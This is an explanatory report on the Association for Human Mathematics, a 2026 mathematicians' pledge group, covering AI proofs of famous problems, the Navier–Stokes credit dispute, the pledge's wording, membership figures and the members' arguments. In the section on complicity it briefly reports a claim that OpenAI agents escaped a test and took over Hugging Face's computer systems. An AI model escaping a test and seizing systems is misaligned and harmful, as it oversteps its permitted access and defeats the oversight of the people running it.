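# The Association for Human Mathematics and Its Members' Pledge on AI

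## Events that led mathematicians to organise against AI companies

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is an organisation of research mathematicians whose members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies and not to publish AI-generated mathematical text. About two thirds of members have also made an optional third promise, not to use AI models in their research. The AHM announced itself on 12 September 2026, four days after OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It passed 1,000 members in October.

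### How mathematicians produce and accept results

Research in mathematics often starts from a conjecture, a precise claim that somebody has good reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof derives the claim step by step from facts mathematicians already accept, showing that it holds in every case. A counterexample, a single case where the claim fails, disproves it.

The mathematician writes up the argument as a paper and usually posts it as a preprint, a version anyone can read before a journal has judged it. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read on the server arXiv, as Sloman (2026) noted in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. A journal editor then sends the paper to referees, specialists who check it unpaid and may need many months for a hard one. Much of the scrutiny happens outside the journals, among the few people who know the area well enough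 to follow the argument. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without payment, described the norms behind this process in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Those who make a major advance also explain it at seminars and conferences and answer questions.

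Jobs depend on the same papers. Most mathematicians who stay in research after a doctorate spend some years in fixed-term postdoctoral posts and compete for a smaller number of permanent ones, largely on the strength of what they have proved. Solving one famous problem can be enough to get a permanent post. Howlett wrote in *The summer AI ate math* that any one of three results AI models produced in mid-2026 would, a few months earlier, have won a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job (one that normally leads to a permanent post).

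### AI models and formal verification

The AI models in these events are large language models or systems built on them. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of text, and it can then answer a written request, called a prompt, with text, computer code or a proof. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools that let it do things such as run programs. Many agents can work on one problem and exchange messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, but each also has newer models that outsiders cannot use.

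A model can write a false proof as fluently as a true one, and the mistakes are often hard to spot. Formal verification addresses this by having somebody, nowadays often another AI model, rewrite the proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check that every step follows. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people must still check that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one they set out to prove. If a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers but types "infinitely many odd numbers" by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof about odd numbers without warning. A Lean certificate also doesn't mean that anybody has understood the argument.

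### June to August 2026

Mathematicians had begun organising over concerns about AI before the AHM was founded. In autumn 2025, around 60 researchers and policymakers met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss AI in mathematics. On 2 June 2026, a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement on responsible use. They objected, among other things, to companies that publicise results on a commercial timetable before mathematicians can assess them. The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration.

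Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that in May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Meanwhile, journal editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the Union's publishing committee, told Sloman that AI could be extremely useful when used responsibly, but that this benefit was becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it".

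Then the results came faster. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample fitted into a single social media post. ChatGPT had just solved two other major open problems. Math Scholar's list also included a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, and solutions to several problems that Erdős had left open.

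All this happened around the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is held every four years and met that July in Philadelphia. In the central lecture on 24 July, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, probably the best-known living mathematician, spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, at the same congress and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026) included an obscene comment on the move from an unnamed professor.

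Some mathematicians reacted without anger. Miek Messerschmidt, in Johannesburg, gave Anthropic's Claude a problem he had been unable to solve and had the solution within half an hour. He told Allison he was disconcerted, but also relieved that he could stop pursuing a dead end. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, who had helped check one of OpenAI's proofs, wrote that even if the models got no better, people would probably find it very difficult to compete with them at solving problems.

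### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids, and engineers and weather forecasters use them routinely. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so under these equations, or whether its speed could somewhere grow without limit within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a singularity, or "blowup". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Up to September 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven.

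The problem, as officially stated, can be solved either by proving that the motion always stays smooth or by constructing a single blowup. In the blowup construction, an outside force may push the fluid, as long as the force varies smoothly.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had opened up the second way. By 2023 they had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Their method stacks infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved and driven by a smooth force. The combined flow blows up, but the combined force is not smooth, so a construction of this kind could not meet the prize conditions.

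Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked on the problem in a personal capacity, took up this method and spent about a year on it with help from Anthropic and OpenAI models. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, a result that Scientific American called worthy of any award in mathematics. By 22 August they had a version verified in Lean. Buckmaster described the models' first proof as "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two delayed publication so they could rewrite it in a form other people could follow.

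In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI's researchers described how they reached their proof. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, which they had been training since 28 August, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler result to build on. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The company's GPT-6 Astra model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several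 million dollars.

OpenAI's staff steered the agents that did the mathematics. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and pushed them towards different approaches. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

On 6 September OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company says it believed that they too had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a joint announcement recognising their priority. Buckmaster remembers two offers, including one for him to write up OpenAI's result without Alpöge, and says he declined both. Just before midnight on 7 September he released three papers, with an apology for their quality and a statement about the affair. OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later.

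OpenAI accepts that a rumour about other people's work prompted its effort, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the Euler result for a smooth force. The remaining dispute is whether anything from their unpublished work reached OpenAI's model. Buckmaster had reason to wonder, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying the route through a smooth force, and he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

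OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified" data from the pair's use of its products (records stripped of names) had helped to improve its models. Some of the evidence favours the company. It had given its agents all the official variants of the problem, so nobody needed a tip to try the smooth force. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was publicly known. The Euler result that the agents found first also differs from the one in Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. However, only OpenAI can inspect its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the pair's data helped to improve the models.

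The caveat may have mattered more than the denial to other mathematicians, many of whom used these products daily on unpublished ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. People argued much less about which humans deserved credit. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

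### September and October 2026

On Friday 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration against the companies' race to solve famous problems. Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, was among them. He wrote on his blog that week that the situation had deteriorated markedly.

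The AHM's founders announced the association the next day on *Proofs and Prompts*, a blog about AI and mathematics. Their notice, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), stated the main goal as protecting mathematics and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". The blog's editors had the text by 11 September, the day the Fields medallists published theirs, and preparations had begun before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was known, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The dispute gave the founders a much larger audience for a project they had already started.

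OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several senior mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred to set up their own body, AGMAI, and OpenAI agreed. AGMAI announced itself on 21 September, with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as its host. Martin Hairer, one of its nine members, acknowledged in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that OpenAI's response to the declaration had originally prompted the group's creation, but he insisted that the group was independent. He wrote that OpenAI takes no part in its discussions and that the members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

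On the same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the results. It asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published recommendations on 29 September. These began with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot access.

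A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics at once. The AHM's communications group responded the next day in the first of the association's *Statements* (2026). It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged all mathematicians, not only those who had signed the pledge, to stop working with OpenAI.

Membership kept growing, and the general press took notice once it passed a thousand. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), a French report of 22 October, counted 1,008 members on the previous day and correctly explained that giving up AI in research was optional. Other outlets missed this. The French site Developpez.com ran the headline *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* ("More than a thousand mathematicians pledge not to use AI"). 凤凰网's *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026),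 an article that a user had uploaded to the Chinese news portal Phoenix, said that all the thousand-odd members had sworn off AI in their research, although about a third had made no such promise.

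## What members promise and how many made each promise

AHM members must make two promises, one about AI companies and one about AI-generated text. Only a third, optional promise bars them from using an AI model to do mathematics, and the members who make it belong to the association's "AI-free caucus". The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page gives the full wording.

### Joining the association

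The AHM charges no fees, and its founders describe it as run collectively by mathematicians at all career stages. A statement of purpose was on its website by 10 September, two days before the public announcement. Members can join working groups. The three central topics are teaching, hiring practices and journal policies. The founders want members to draft policies for journals, departments and professional organisations.

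On its membership page, the AHM limits membership to people in the mathematical research community "at the graduate level and higher", although it wrote in its founding announcement that "Anyone is free to join". The limit excludes undergraduates and, presumably, people who do mathematics as a hobby. People sign up through an online form.

The association publishes a list of every member's name, updates it about once a week and puts a small square beside the names of people in the caucus. A hiring committee or a journalist can look up whether a mathematician has promised to do research without AI. Members also promise to tell their collaborators about the commitments. Collaborators don't have to sign anything, but a joint paper has to comply with the commitments for the member to keep them, so the pledge also affects some people who never joined.

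The membership text calls the promises "general commitments". It sets no penalty for breaking one and no procedure for deciding whether somebody has. As Actu Alt Plus pointed out, membership is a public signature and not a rule of any journal or university. Members are bound mostly by their own word and by the embarrassment of breaking a promise that anyone can look up. The commitments alone leave quite a few everyday situations unclear, though the association's membership FAQ may be more specific about them.

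### Working with AI companies

Members promise not to work with commercial AI companies by providing "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". The founding announcement shortens this to not working "for" AI companies, which is much narrower, because people can work with a company without being employed or paid by it.

The promise clearly rules out a job at an AI company. It has no exception for safety work, so a member who followed Jacob Tsimerman to OpenAI would break it. It also rules out paid problem-writing. AI companies pay mathematicians to write hard problems with known answers, which they use to train and test their models, and anyone who writes them provides both labour and mathematical knowledge. The wording is less clear if a contractor or non-profit commissions the problems and passes them on, since the member isn't dealing directly with the AI company.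 But a member who knew where the problems were going would find it hard to argue that the promise didn't apply.

The pledge also covers unpaid advice. AGMAI's members take no money from the companies, but their advice is still consultation, so on the plain wording none of them could belong to the AHM while serving. In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the AHM's communications group criticised OpenAI for ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice. This is slightly awkward, because the group was relying on a body that the AHM's own members have promised not to sit on. AHM members could still have answered AGMAI's public request for views, because AGMAI is not a company.

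The promise more clearly rules out publicity, such as Terence Tao's appearance in a promotional video for OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster isn't a member, but a member who accepted the joint announcement that OpenAI says it offered him would also break the promise. Timothy Gowers helped to check one of OpenAI's proofs, and a member who did that at the company's request would be acting as a consultant. A member can still write a blog post explaining or criticizing a proof after its release, because that isn't working with the company, even though the company may benefit from the attention.

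The promise may or may not apply to a talk at a company-sponsored workshop. If the company organises the event, the promise fairly clearly applies, because the speaker gives the company mathematical knowledge and a name to put on the programme. If a university organises it and the company pays some of the travel costs, the speaker deals with the university, but the company's logo is on the poster next to the speaker's name. Two conscientious members could reasonably decide differently about accepting that invitation.

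The promise covers what members give to companies but doesn't mention what they accept from them. Actu Alt Plus reported that OpenAI is financing a programme at the Simons Foundation, an American funder of mathematics and science. A member who took a grant from the programme would break the promise as written only if the grant required some service to OpenAI in return, though many members would probably refuse the money anyway.

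The text also does not define a commercial AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic obviously qualify. Google sells AI models too, but it is less clear whether a member may help a Google team with a routing problem unrelated to AI. University laboratories and public institutes that build AI models are not commercial, so members may still work with them.

Mathematicians deal with these companies mostly as customers. What they type into a chatbot may help to improve the models, and OpenAI could not rule this out in the Navier–Stokes dispute. A member who gives a chatbot an unpublished lemma might therefore literally be providing a company with mathematical knowledge.

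The association almost certainly did not mean to count using commercial chatbots in research as collaboration. If it had, every member would already have had to give them up, and the optional promise would add very little. The same reasoning probably applies to the communications group's appeal of 7 October against working with OpenAI, since members already had to end any collaboration with the company in order to join. It is unclear whether the group also wanted people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

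### Publishing AI-generated text

The promise about text covers papers, reviews, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books. A referee report normally goes only to an editor and the paper's authors, so "publishing" here must mean something broader than making a text public. A lecturer who had a chatbot write a problem sheet for 20 students would presumably break the promise, but one who had it write an email about a committee meeting would not, because the email isn't a mathematical text.

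The promise covers how a paper is written, not where its ideas came from. A member outside the caucus could ask a model for a proof, work through it until they understood every step, and then write it up in their own words. The paper would comply even though the model had made the whole mathematical discovery. Buckmaster and Alpöge intended something similar when they delayed publication to rewrite their models' "horrendous" proof. A member who found a proof without any help but had a chatbot turn the notes into a paper would break the promise.

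The founders see writing as more than a way to present a proof. In its statement of purpose, the Association for Human Mathematics argues that mathematicians develop expertise "through writing and careful thinking", so on its view someone who hands over the writing also gives up some of the learning.

Language polishing is probably the hardest everyday case, because so many mathematicians publish in English without being native speakers. Members promise to publish only their own writing, "as opposed to outputs of AI tools". An author who asks a model for a list of grammatical mistakes and corrects them by hand is still publishing their own writing. If the author pastes in a paragraph and the model returns a smoother version, that version is an output of an AI tool, even if the changes are small. On a strict reading, a machine translation of a whole paper breaks the promise more clearly, although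 the author wrote every sentence of the original. A more lenient reader could reply that the model has edited or translated these texts and hasn't "generated" them. The wording supports both readings, but the strict one is harder on mathematicians who aren't native English speakers.

When a co-author uses a chatbot, whether the member has kept the promise depends on what it was used for. If the co-author drafts the introduction with one and nobody rewrites it before publication, the member has published AI-generated text under their own name. If the co-author only used the chatbot to look for a proof, and the two mathematicians then wrote the paper themselves, an ordinary member has kept the promise. The duty to tell collaborators is useful here because it is much easier to agree on chatbot use before anyone has written a draft.

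A mathematician who formally verifies a proof by writing it in Lean by hand keeps the pledge, since no AI model has generated anything. If a model translates the proof into Lean, it is debatable whether the resulting file is a "mathematical text", but it is certainly an output of an AI tool, so a cautious member would not publish it. The member could still run the check privately and report that the proof passed, but readers could not inspect the file to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If the association objects to AI-written prose but not to AI-written formal proofs, an explicit exception would help.

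Members can cite a theorem that an AI model found, because stating a result in their own words and giving a reference is not publishing generated text. If citation were banned, members who study fluids would have to write as if the Navier–Stokes problem were still open. An editor who accepts someone else's AI-written paper probably doesn't break the promise either, since it covers members' own writing and the association has left journal policy to a working group.

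### Using AI in research

Members of the AI-free caucus promise not to use AI models "in a research capacity". They find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions "without prompting" AI tools. The promise covers every AI model, whoever made it, so a member who asked a free model running on their office computer for a proof would break it, even without dealing with any company.

The association gives those three activities as examples, so the promise presumably covers similar ones. Asking a chatbot whether a lemma is already known looks like research use, and so does having it write a program to search for counterexamples. Correcting grammar does not, so the caucus promise adds nothing about language polishing to what every member has already agreed. Caucus members can also let a chatbot plan a trip to a conference. Some search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results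 whether or not the user wants one, and it would be silly to blame anybody for that.

Co-authors pose a bigger difficulty for caucus members than for ordinary members. If a colleague gets the key lemma of a joint project from a chatbot, the caucus member has not prompted anything, so on a literal reading the promise is intact. But a mathematician who regularly worked this way would be doing AI-assisted research indirectly, and the founders would be unlikely to approve. Building on a published theorem is different, because the caucus member played no part in producing it and people in many fields would struggle to avoid every result that came from a model. For the same reason, caucus members can read the files in the October release.

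The conditions for ordinary members are much milder than the association's stated view of AI. In its statement of purpose, the association says that AI tools "pose a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding", but a mathematician who regularly uses a chatbot can still be a full member. The membership text expresses support for colleagues who choose not to use AI tools in their mathematics, but doesn't ask all members to do the same. This is probably partly to help recruitment, since the founders' announcement invited anyone with "reservations or doubts" about the way things were going, and a compulsory ban would have kept many of those people out.

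### How many made each promise

The Association for Human Mathematics listed 808 members on 8 October, two days after the October release. Actu Alt Plus counted 1,008 on 21 October.

| | 8 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 808 | 1,008 | +200 |
| In the AI-free caucus | 532 (66%) | 654 (65%) | +122 |
| Outside the caucus | 276 (34%) | 354 (35%) | +78 |

The caucus gained 122 people, 61% of the net increase. It would have gained about 132 if it had grown in proportion to its earlier share of the membership. A difference of ten is too small to show that newer members are less strict, especially since some people may have left, and others may have joined the caucus after becoming members.

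Growth seems to have slowed, from an average of about 31 new members a day between the association's announcement and 8 October to about 15 a day over the next 13 days. These rates are rough because the list can be up to a week out of date. Still, most of the early members appear to have joined in the first rush after the Navier–Stokes dispute, before OpenAI published its 700 files and the general press took much notice.

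The 354 members outside the caucus have made no public promise about how they do research. Some may never use an AI model but dislike the idea of a mark beside their name, or want to remain free to use one later. Others may use one every day. Nobody is measuring whether the 654 caucus members keep their promise. The totals also mix graduate students with senior professors, so they are a poor measure of the members' institutional power.

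### How the headlines changed the pledge

The Developpez.com headline, *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, attributed to the whole membership a promise that 654 people had made, overstating the number by more than half. The article's summary also got the compulsory promises wrong, listing them as promises not to work for AI companies and to avoid using those companies' models. It omitted the promise about published text, which every member has made, and included a version of the optional promise instead.

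The Chinese article on 凤凰网, dated 23 October, made the same substitution. Further down, it reported that many participants would refuse to publish AI-produced results they could not fully understand or verify themselves. The pledge they signed is stricter, because members promise not to publish AI-generated text even when they understand it perfectly.

These two reports probably share a source. The Chinese one credits unnamed "foreign media", and both misname the association as one of "human mathematicians". The source was most likely an English-language report from about 22 October, though neither article identifies one. If they do share a source, their agreement is weak evidence for the claim, because both could have copied the same error.

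The Chinese headline added two errors. It described the members as "top" mathematicians, although any graduate student in the field can join. It also said they refused to let their knowledge be scraped (copied automatically from the web), but they made no such promise. The idea may have come from their agreement not to supply mathematical knowledge to AI companies, but members can still post papers on arXiv, where anyone can read them.

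Actu Alt Plus ran a careful report under an accurate headline about 1,008 mathematicians swearing not to publish text written by AI. But the title it supplied to search engines and social media could mislead people who saw nothing else, because it described all 1,008 as refusing "l'IA d'OpenAI" (OpenAI's AI), which about a third of them remain free to use.

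## The members' case for refusing

In its statement of purpose, the Association for Human Mathematics argues that AI tools damage mathematical understanding and that AI companies are using the subject to advertise their products. It doesn't want mathematicians to be complicit in the harm it thinks the industry does to society, the environment and the economy. It also warns that students are losing the chance to learn mathematics deeply. The full headline of *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* gives the members' aims as keeping mathematics a rewarding human activity and protecting academic careers. Some members surely want both, but the association's own pages put the concerns above first. The statement doesn't mention academic jobs, although in their announcement the founders spoke of protecting the "practitioners" of mathematics.

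The statement is four paragraphs long and mostly asserts its claims. The fuller arguments are in essays by two mathematicians who were writing before the association existed. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich of Baruch College in New York made what he called "the case for total opposition" to AI in mathematics. He wrote the first draft in late July and asked like-minded colleagues to find each other. He received about 150 emails from mathematicians in the six weeks after he first circulated it, and he says these led to the AHM's formation. By his account, the association launched on 9 September with a group of over 100. He doesn't say in the essay whether he is a member, but he very likely is.

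Tasmin Chu, a 24-year-old doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote *Mathematicians need to act* in response to ten results that OpenAI had announced that summer, including a proof that there are "nonsofic" groups, which finite permutations cannot approximate. She was most struck by the cost, about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. In August she defended her position at greater length in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, stressing that the views were solely her own. Both posts predate the AHM, so they don't show whether she later joined. Her essays and Weinreich's are not association policy.

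### Understanding comes from doing the work

The association argues that people develop expertise through writing and hard thought, and that mathematics advances only if people have that expertise. If machines write the papers and other machines read them, it says, people will gradually lose it.

Weinreich starts from the mathematician William Thurston's view that practising mathematics is an end in itself. Mathematicians are invited to speak about whatever they last proved, regardless of its importance, and doctoral students can choose their own problems as long as the papers are good. This would be odd if only the answers mattered. On his account, a paper certifies that its author did the thinking and came to understand a piece of mathematics completely. A paper written by a model certifies nothing about its named author, even if it contains the same theorem.

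Weinreich opens with an experiment from July. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the problem to an AI system called Danus before releasing the paper. Without access to Cheng's work, Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote it up. This alarmed Weinreich more than the famous counterexamples, because most research consists of dense, specialised papers like Cheng's.

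Terence Tao has suggested that some of the prestige for finding proofs should pass to the people who check and digest them. Weinreich doubts that this would preserve much understanding, because people understand best what they have written up themselves. He also points out that Tao's published "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample drew on AI-generated thoughts. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which guarantees a win and a loss, or two draws, without the novice understanding either game. Chu compares a profession that only reads proofs to people studying Latin, who can put together a few phrases but rely on the old texts for real composition.

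This argument best supports the promise not to publish AI-generated text. It also supports giving up AI in research, because finding a proof takes at least as much hard thought as writing one up. But the AHM makes only the promise about text compulsory, so members may still write up a chatbot's proof. A member could reply that the compulsory promise is a minimum that people with different views can accept, and that anybody who has rewritten a proof line by line will at least understand it. That seems fair, but a member who says this concedes that the pledge protects only the writing and leaves the use of AI in research to individual choice.

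Weinreich's own plan for journals raises a further difficulty. He would let anyone who shows an author's level of understanding of a paper become its "co-owner", even after publication. If people can do this, they can fully understand a proof they didn't write, and presumably one that a model wrote. He could answer that very few would manage it just by reading, since explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can take a graduate course. But then the understanding comes from explaining the proof, and mathematicians could explain AI-generated proofs too.

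Chu thinks the strongest objection to her view is that a ban on AI might itself reduce human understanding, perhaps enormously, by slowing the progress that people want to understand. Her first answer is that if models outdo people at research, many will lose interest in mathematics altogether. She then decides it is more honest to concede that mathematicians would make less progress without AI, but says they should refuse to use it anyway for ethical reasons. So even by her account, the argument from understanding isn't enough to justify a ban.

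### Doing mathematics for its own sake

According to an article on 凤凰网, several members said they joined because they see mathematics as a craft that takes long practice, and they value the struggle, the deep thought and the sense of achievement at the end. Some said they did not want to switch off the thinking part of their brains and hand their work to a machine. The article is second-hand and doesn't name these members, so it is poor evidence of how common such reasons are.

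But mathematicians were talking this way long before the AHM. According to an essay in Boston Review, Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium, when he accepted a prize from her, that mathematicians choose their profession "because we like it". Pierre Deligne, an Abel Prize winner, chose a research career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing".

If finding the proof is the valuable part, someone who gets the proof from a model misses that part, whether the model belongs to OpenAI or runs on a laptop. This is the most direct argument for the AI-free caucus, but it does little to support the two compulsory promises. It also gives nobody a reason to object to a colleague's choices, since people who value finding proofs themselves can keep doing so without asking others to give up AI.

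It also leaves open why anybody else should pay. Chu answers that the public gets little from most new theorems anyway, and that taxpayers instead get a community of people who teach calculus, train graduate students and explain mathematics to everyone else. This is a good reason to employ mathematicians, but a weaker one to pay for their research time. A member could say that supervising doctoral students well requires doing research oneself. That is plausible, but the same argument is much weaker for teaching first-year calculus.

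Chu also considers whether mathematicians have a duty to use AI if it speeds up progress, using examples from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. A doctor ought to use an AI tool that diagnoses twice as many patients, and more accurately, but an artist who could use AI to finish a commission in a day instead of a week has no clear duty to do so. Chu compares most pure mathematicians to the artist, but allows that those whose work feeds directly into useful technology may be closer to the doctor.

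### Refusing to help the companies

The argument from complicity is that the AI industry is causing or risking serious harm, that mathematicians' work and reputations help the industry, and that people shouldn't contribute to serious harm, even in a small way.

Weinreich argues that the companies turned to mathematics so early partly because it needs almost no physical work, and partly because the public thinks it is extremely hard, so a model that can do it looks all-powerful. He also argues that theorems have no immediate monetary value, so a company can give them away without losing profits, and that the companies already employed mathematicians who knew which results their colleagues would admire. He criticises First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluated proofs by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, because those three companies funded it. The directors took no pay, but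 some of the money went into research grants for the referees.

Weinreich's concerns about harm extend well beyond data centres. He describes an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and took over computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he fears that similar failures could affect water, food or health services. If that happened, he argues, the public would judge mathematicians by whom they had worked for. Both he and Chu compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. He also suggests that OpenAI's ten mathematical results show a technology with "dangerous levels of willpower". The results show ability rather than willpower, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this claim.

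Chu also objects that the companies trained their models on mathematicians' papers and textbooks and are now using those models in ways that may put mathematicians out of work. Many authors had meant their work to belong to everyone and never expected it to be used to build a private product.

In August the number theorist Michael Harris wrote about the growing opposition to AI in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*. A reader who appears to work at Google disputed the claim about advertising in the comments, calling it a common misconception that companies want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick. The reader said that colleagues at Google had tried mathematical problems on their products for fun. A member could answer that the motive hardly matters, because a famous theorem impresses customers and investors either way. This answer defends the argument from complicity, but not the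 association's stronger claim that the industry chose mathematics as an advertisement.

Complicity is the main argument for the promise not to work with AI companies. By itself, it doesn't rule out a freely available model that a mathematician runs on an office computer, particularly if a university built it, because no company receives money, data or publicity. The caucus excludes such a model anyway, so it has to rely on the arguments about understanding and the value of the activity.

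The argument applies to uses of commercial chatbots that the pledge doesn't rule out. Ordinary members may pay for a subscription, use it to prove a theorem and say so in the paper, all of which helps the company. Chu argues that anyone who proves a new theorem with AI helps these companies, and that more important theorems help them more. A member might reply that one subscription is trivial compared with an expert's labour or endorsement. That reply works for routine use but not for proving a famous conjecture, because the published proof would be excellent publicity.

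The AHM's communications group applied some of these ideas to OpenAI's release in a statement on 7 October. It began by mentioning the lawsuits against OpenAI over plagiarism, copyright and trademarks, and described the files as "purporting to contain" solutions. It complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It also said that OpenAI had used AGMAI to claim legitimacy while ignoring AGMAI's first recommendation, on testing advanced problems with internal models. The group rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI" and return to a science centred on human understanding.

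The complaint about AGMAI is the strongest of these, because a company that asks for advice and then disregards the main point is using its advisers for show. The lawsuits have no bearing on the mathematics. Nobody asked for the proofs, but mathematicians often solve problems without being asked. The group identified no mistake in any of the files. It didn't need one to object to how OpenAI had published them, but by using the word "purporting" it hinted at doubts that it did nothing to support.

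### Training the next generation

Supervisors often start doctoral students on a manageable problem, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. Solving it teaches the students the techniques of their field and gives them a first paper. Chu argues that models are best at these problems. If a model can easily write such a paper, the minimum for a publishable result rises, possibly beyond what a beginner can reach. She notes that Timothy Gowers had raised the same concern, but he also suggested that the new standard might be to use a model to prove something it couldn't prove alone, which could turn out to be easier.

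She gives the example of her own plan for a proof, which would take another person three to six months and about 70 pages to write up. Mathematicians would consider it bad taste to take such an idea from an early-career researcher, so she would once have discussed it freely. Now she thinks someone who heard the plan could perhaps get a finished paper from a leading model for about $200. She expects people to become more secretive as a result.

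Weinreich finds it hard to see why a university should pay a professor to prompt a computer, or how mathematicians could persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer needs them. Chu predicts that early-career mathematicians will leave "en masse" within five years, and says most of the doctoral students her age she talks to would leave if working conditions got worse.

None of the three promises follows directly from this. A student's prospects depend on what companies, journals and other mathematicians do, and one member's refusal to publish AI-generated text doesn't change the standard for a first paper. The argument supports the AHM's working groups on teaching, hiring and journals much better than it supports the promises. A member would probably say that a shared norm starts with such promises. Chu treats the problem as one of cooperation, in which each mathematician gains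 by using a model while the others hold back, but she thinks they all end up worse off if everybody uses one.

However, Chu expected in her first post that AI would become better than humans at proving theorems, possibly within two to five years. She therefore wants universities to reward teaching, textbooks and clear explanation more, and suggests limiting how many papers a person can put out each year. These reforms might help students even if most of their colleagues kept using AI. Chu says mathematicians don't need to be very opposed to AI to support the reforms.

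### Protecting people who abstain

Mathematicians who refuse to use AI may look unproductive if others use it to produce papers faster. Chu objects that this would let a person's ethical or political views restrict their career. The Association for Human Mathematics promises in its membership text to "stand by" colleagues who choose not to use AI tools. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions.

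This helps to explain why the promises are public, and why caucus members have a mark beside their names. A public list lets sympathetic hiring committees see who has decided to avoid AI, but unsympathetic committees can see it too. Members presumably think that being one of several hundred people offers some protection, though a doctoral student applying for a first job is taking a bigger risk than a tenured professor.

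Reserved posts are also hard to reconcile with Chu's objection, because they would close some jobs to people because of their views about AI. Weinreich could reply that departments already reserve posts for particular fields and that most jobs would stay open to everyone. That reply is reasonable if few posts are reserved. But a department would have to take a candidate's word about AI, whereas it can judge from their papers whether they are a number theorist.

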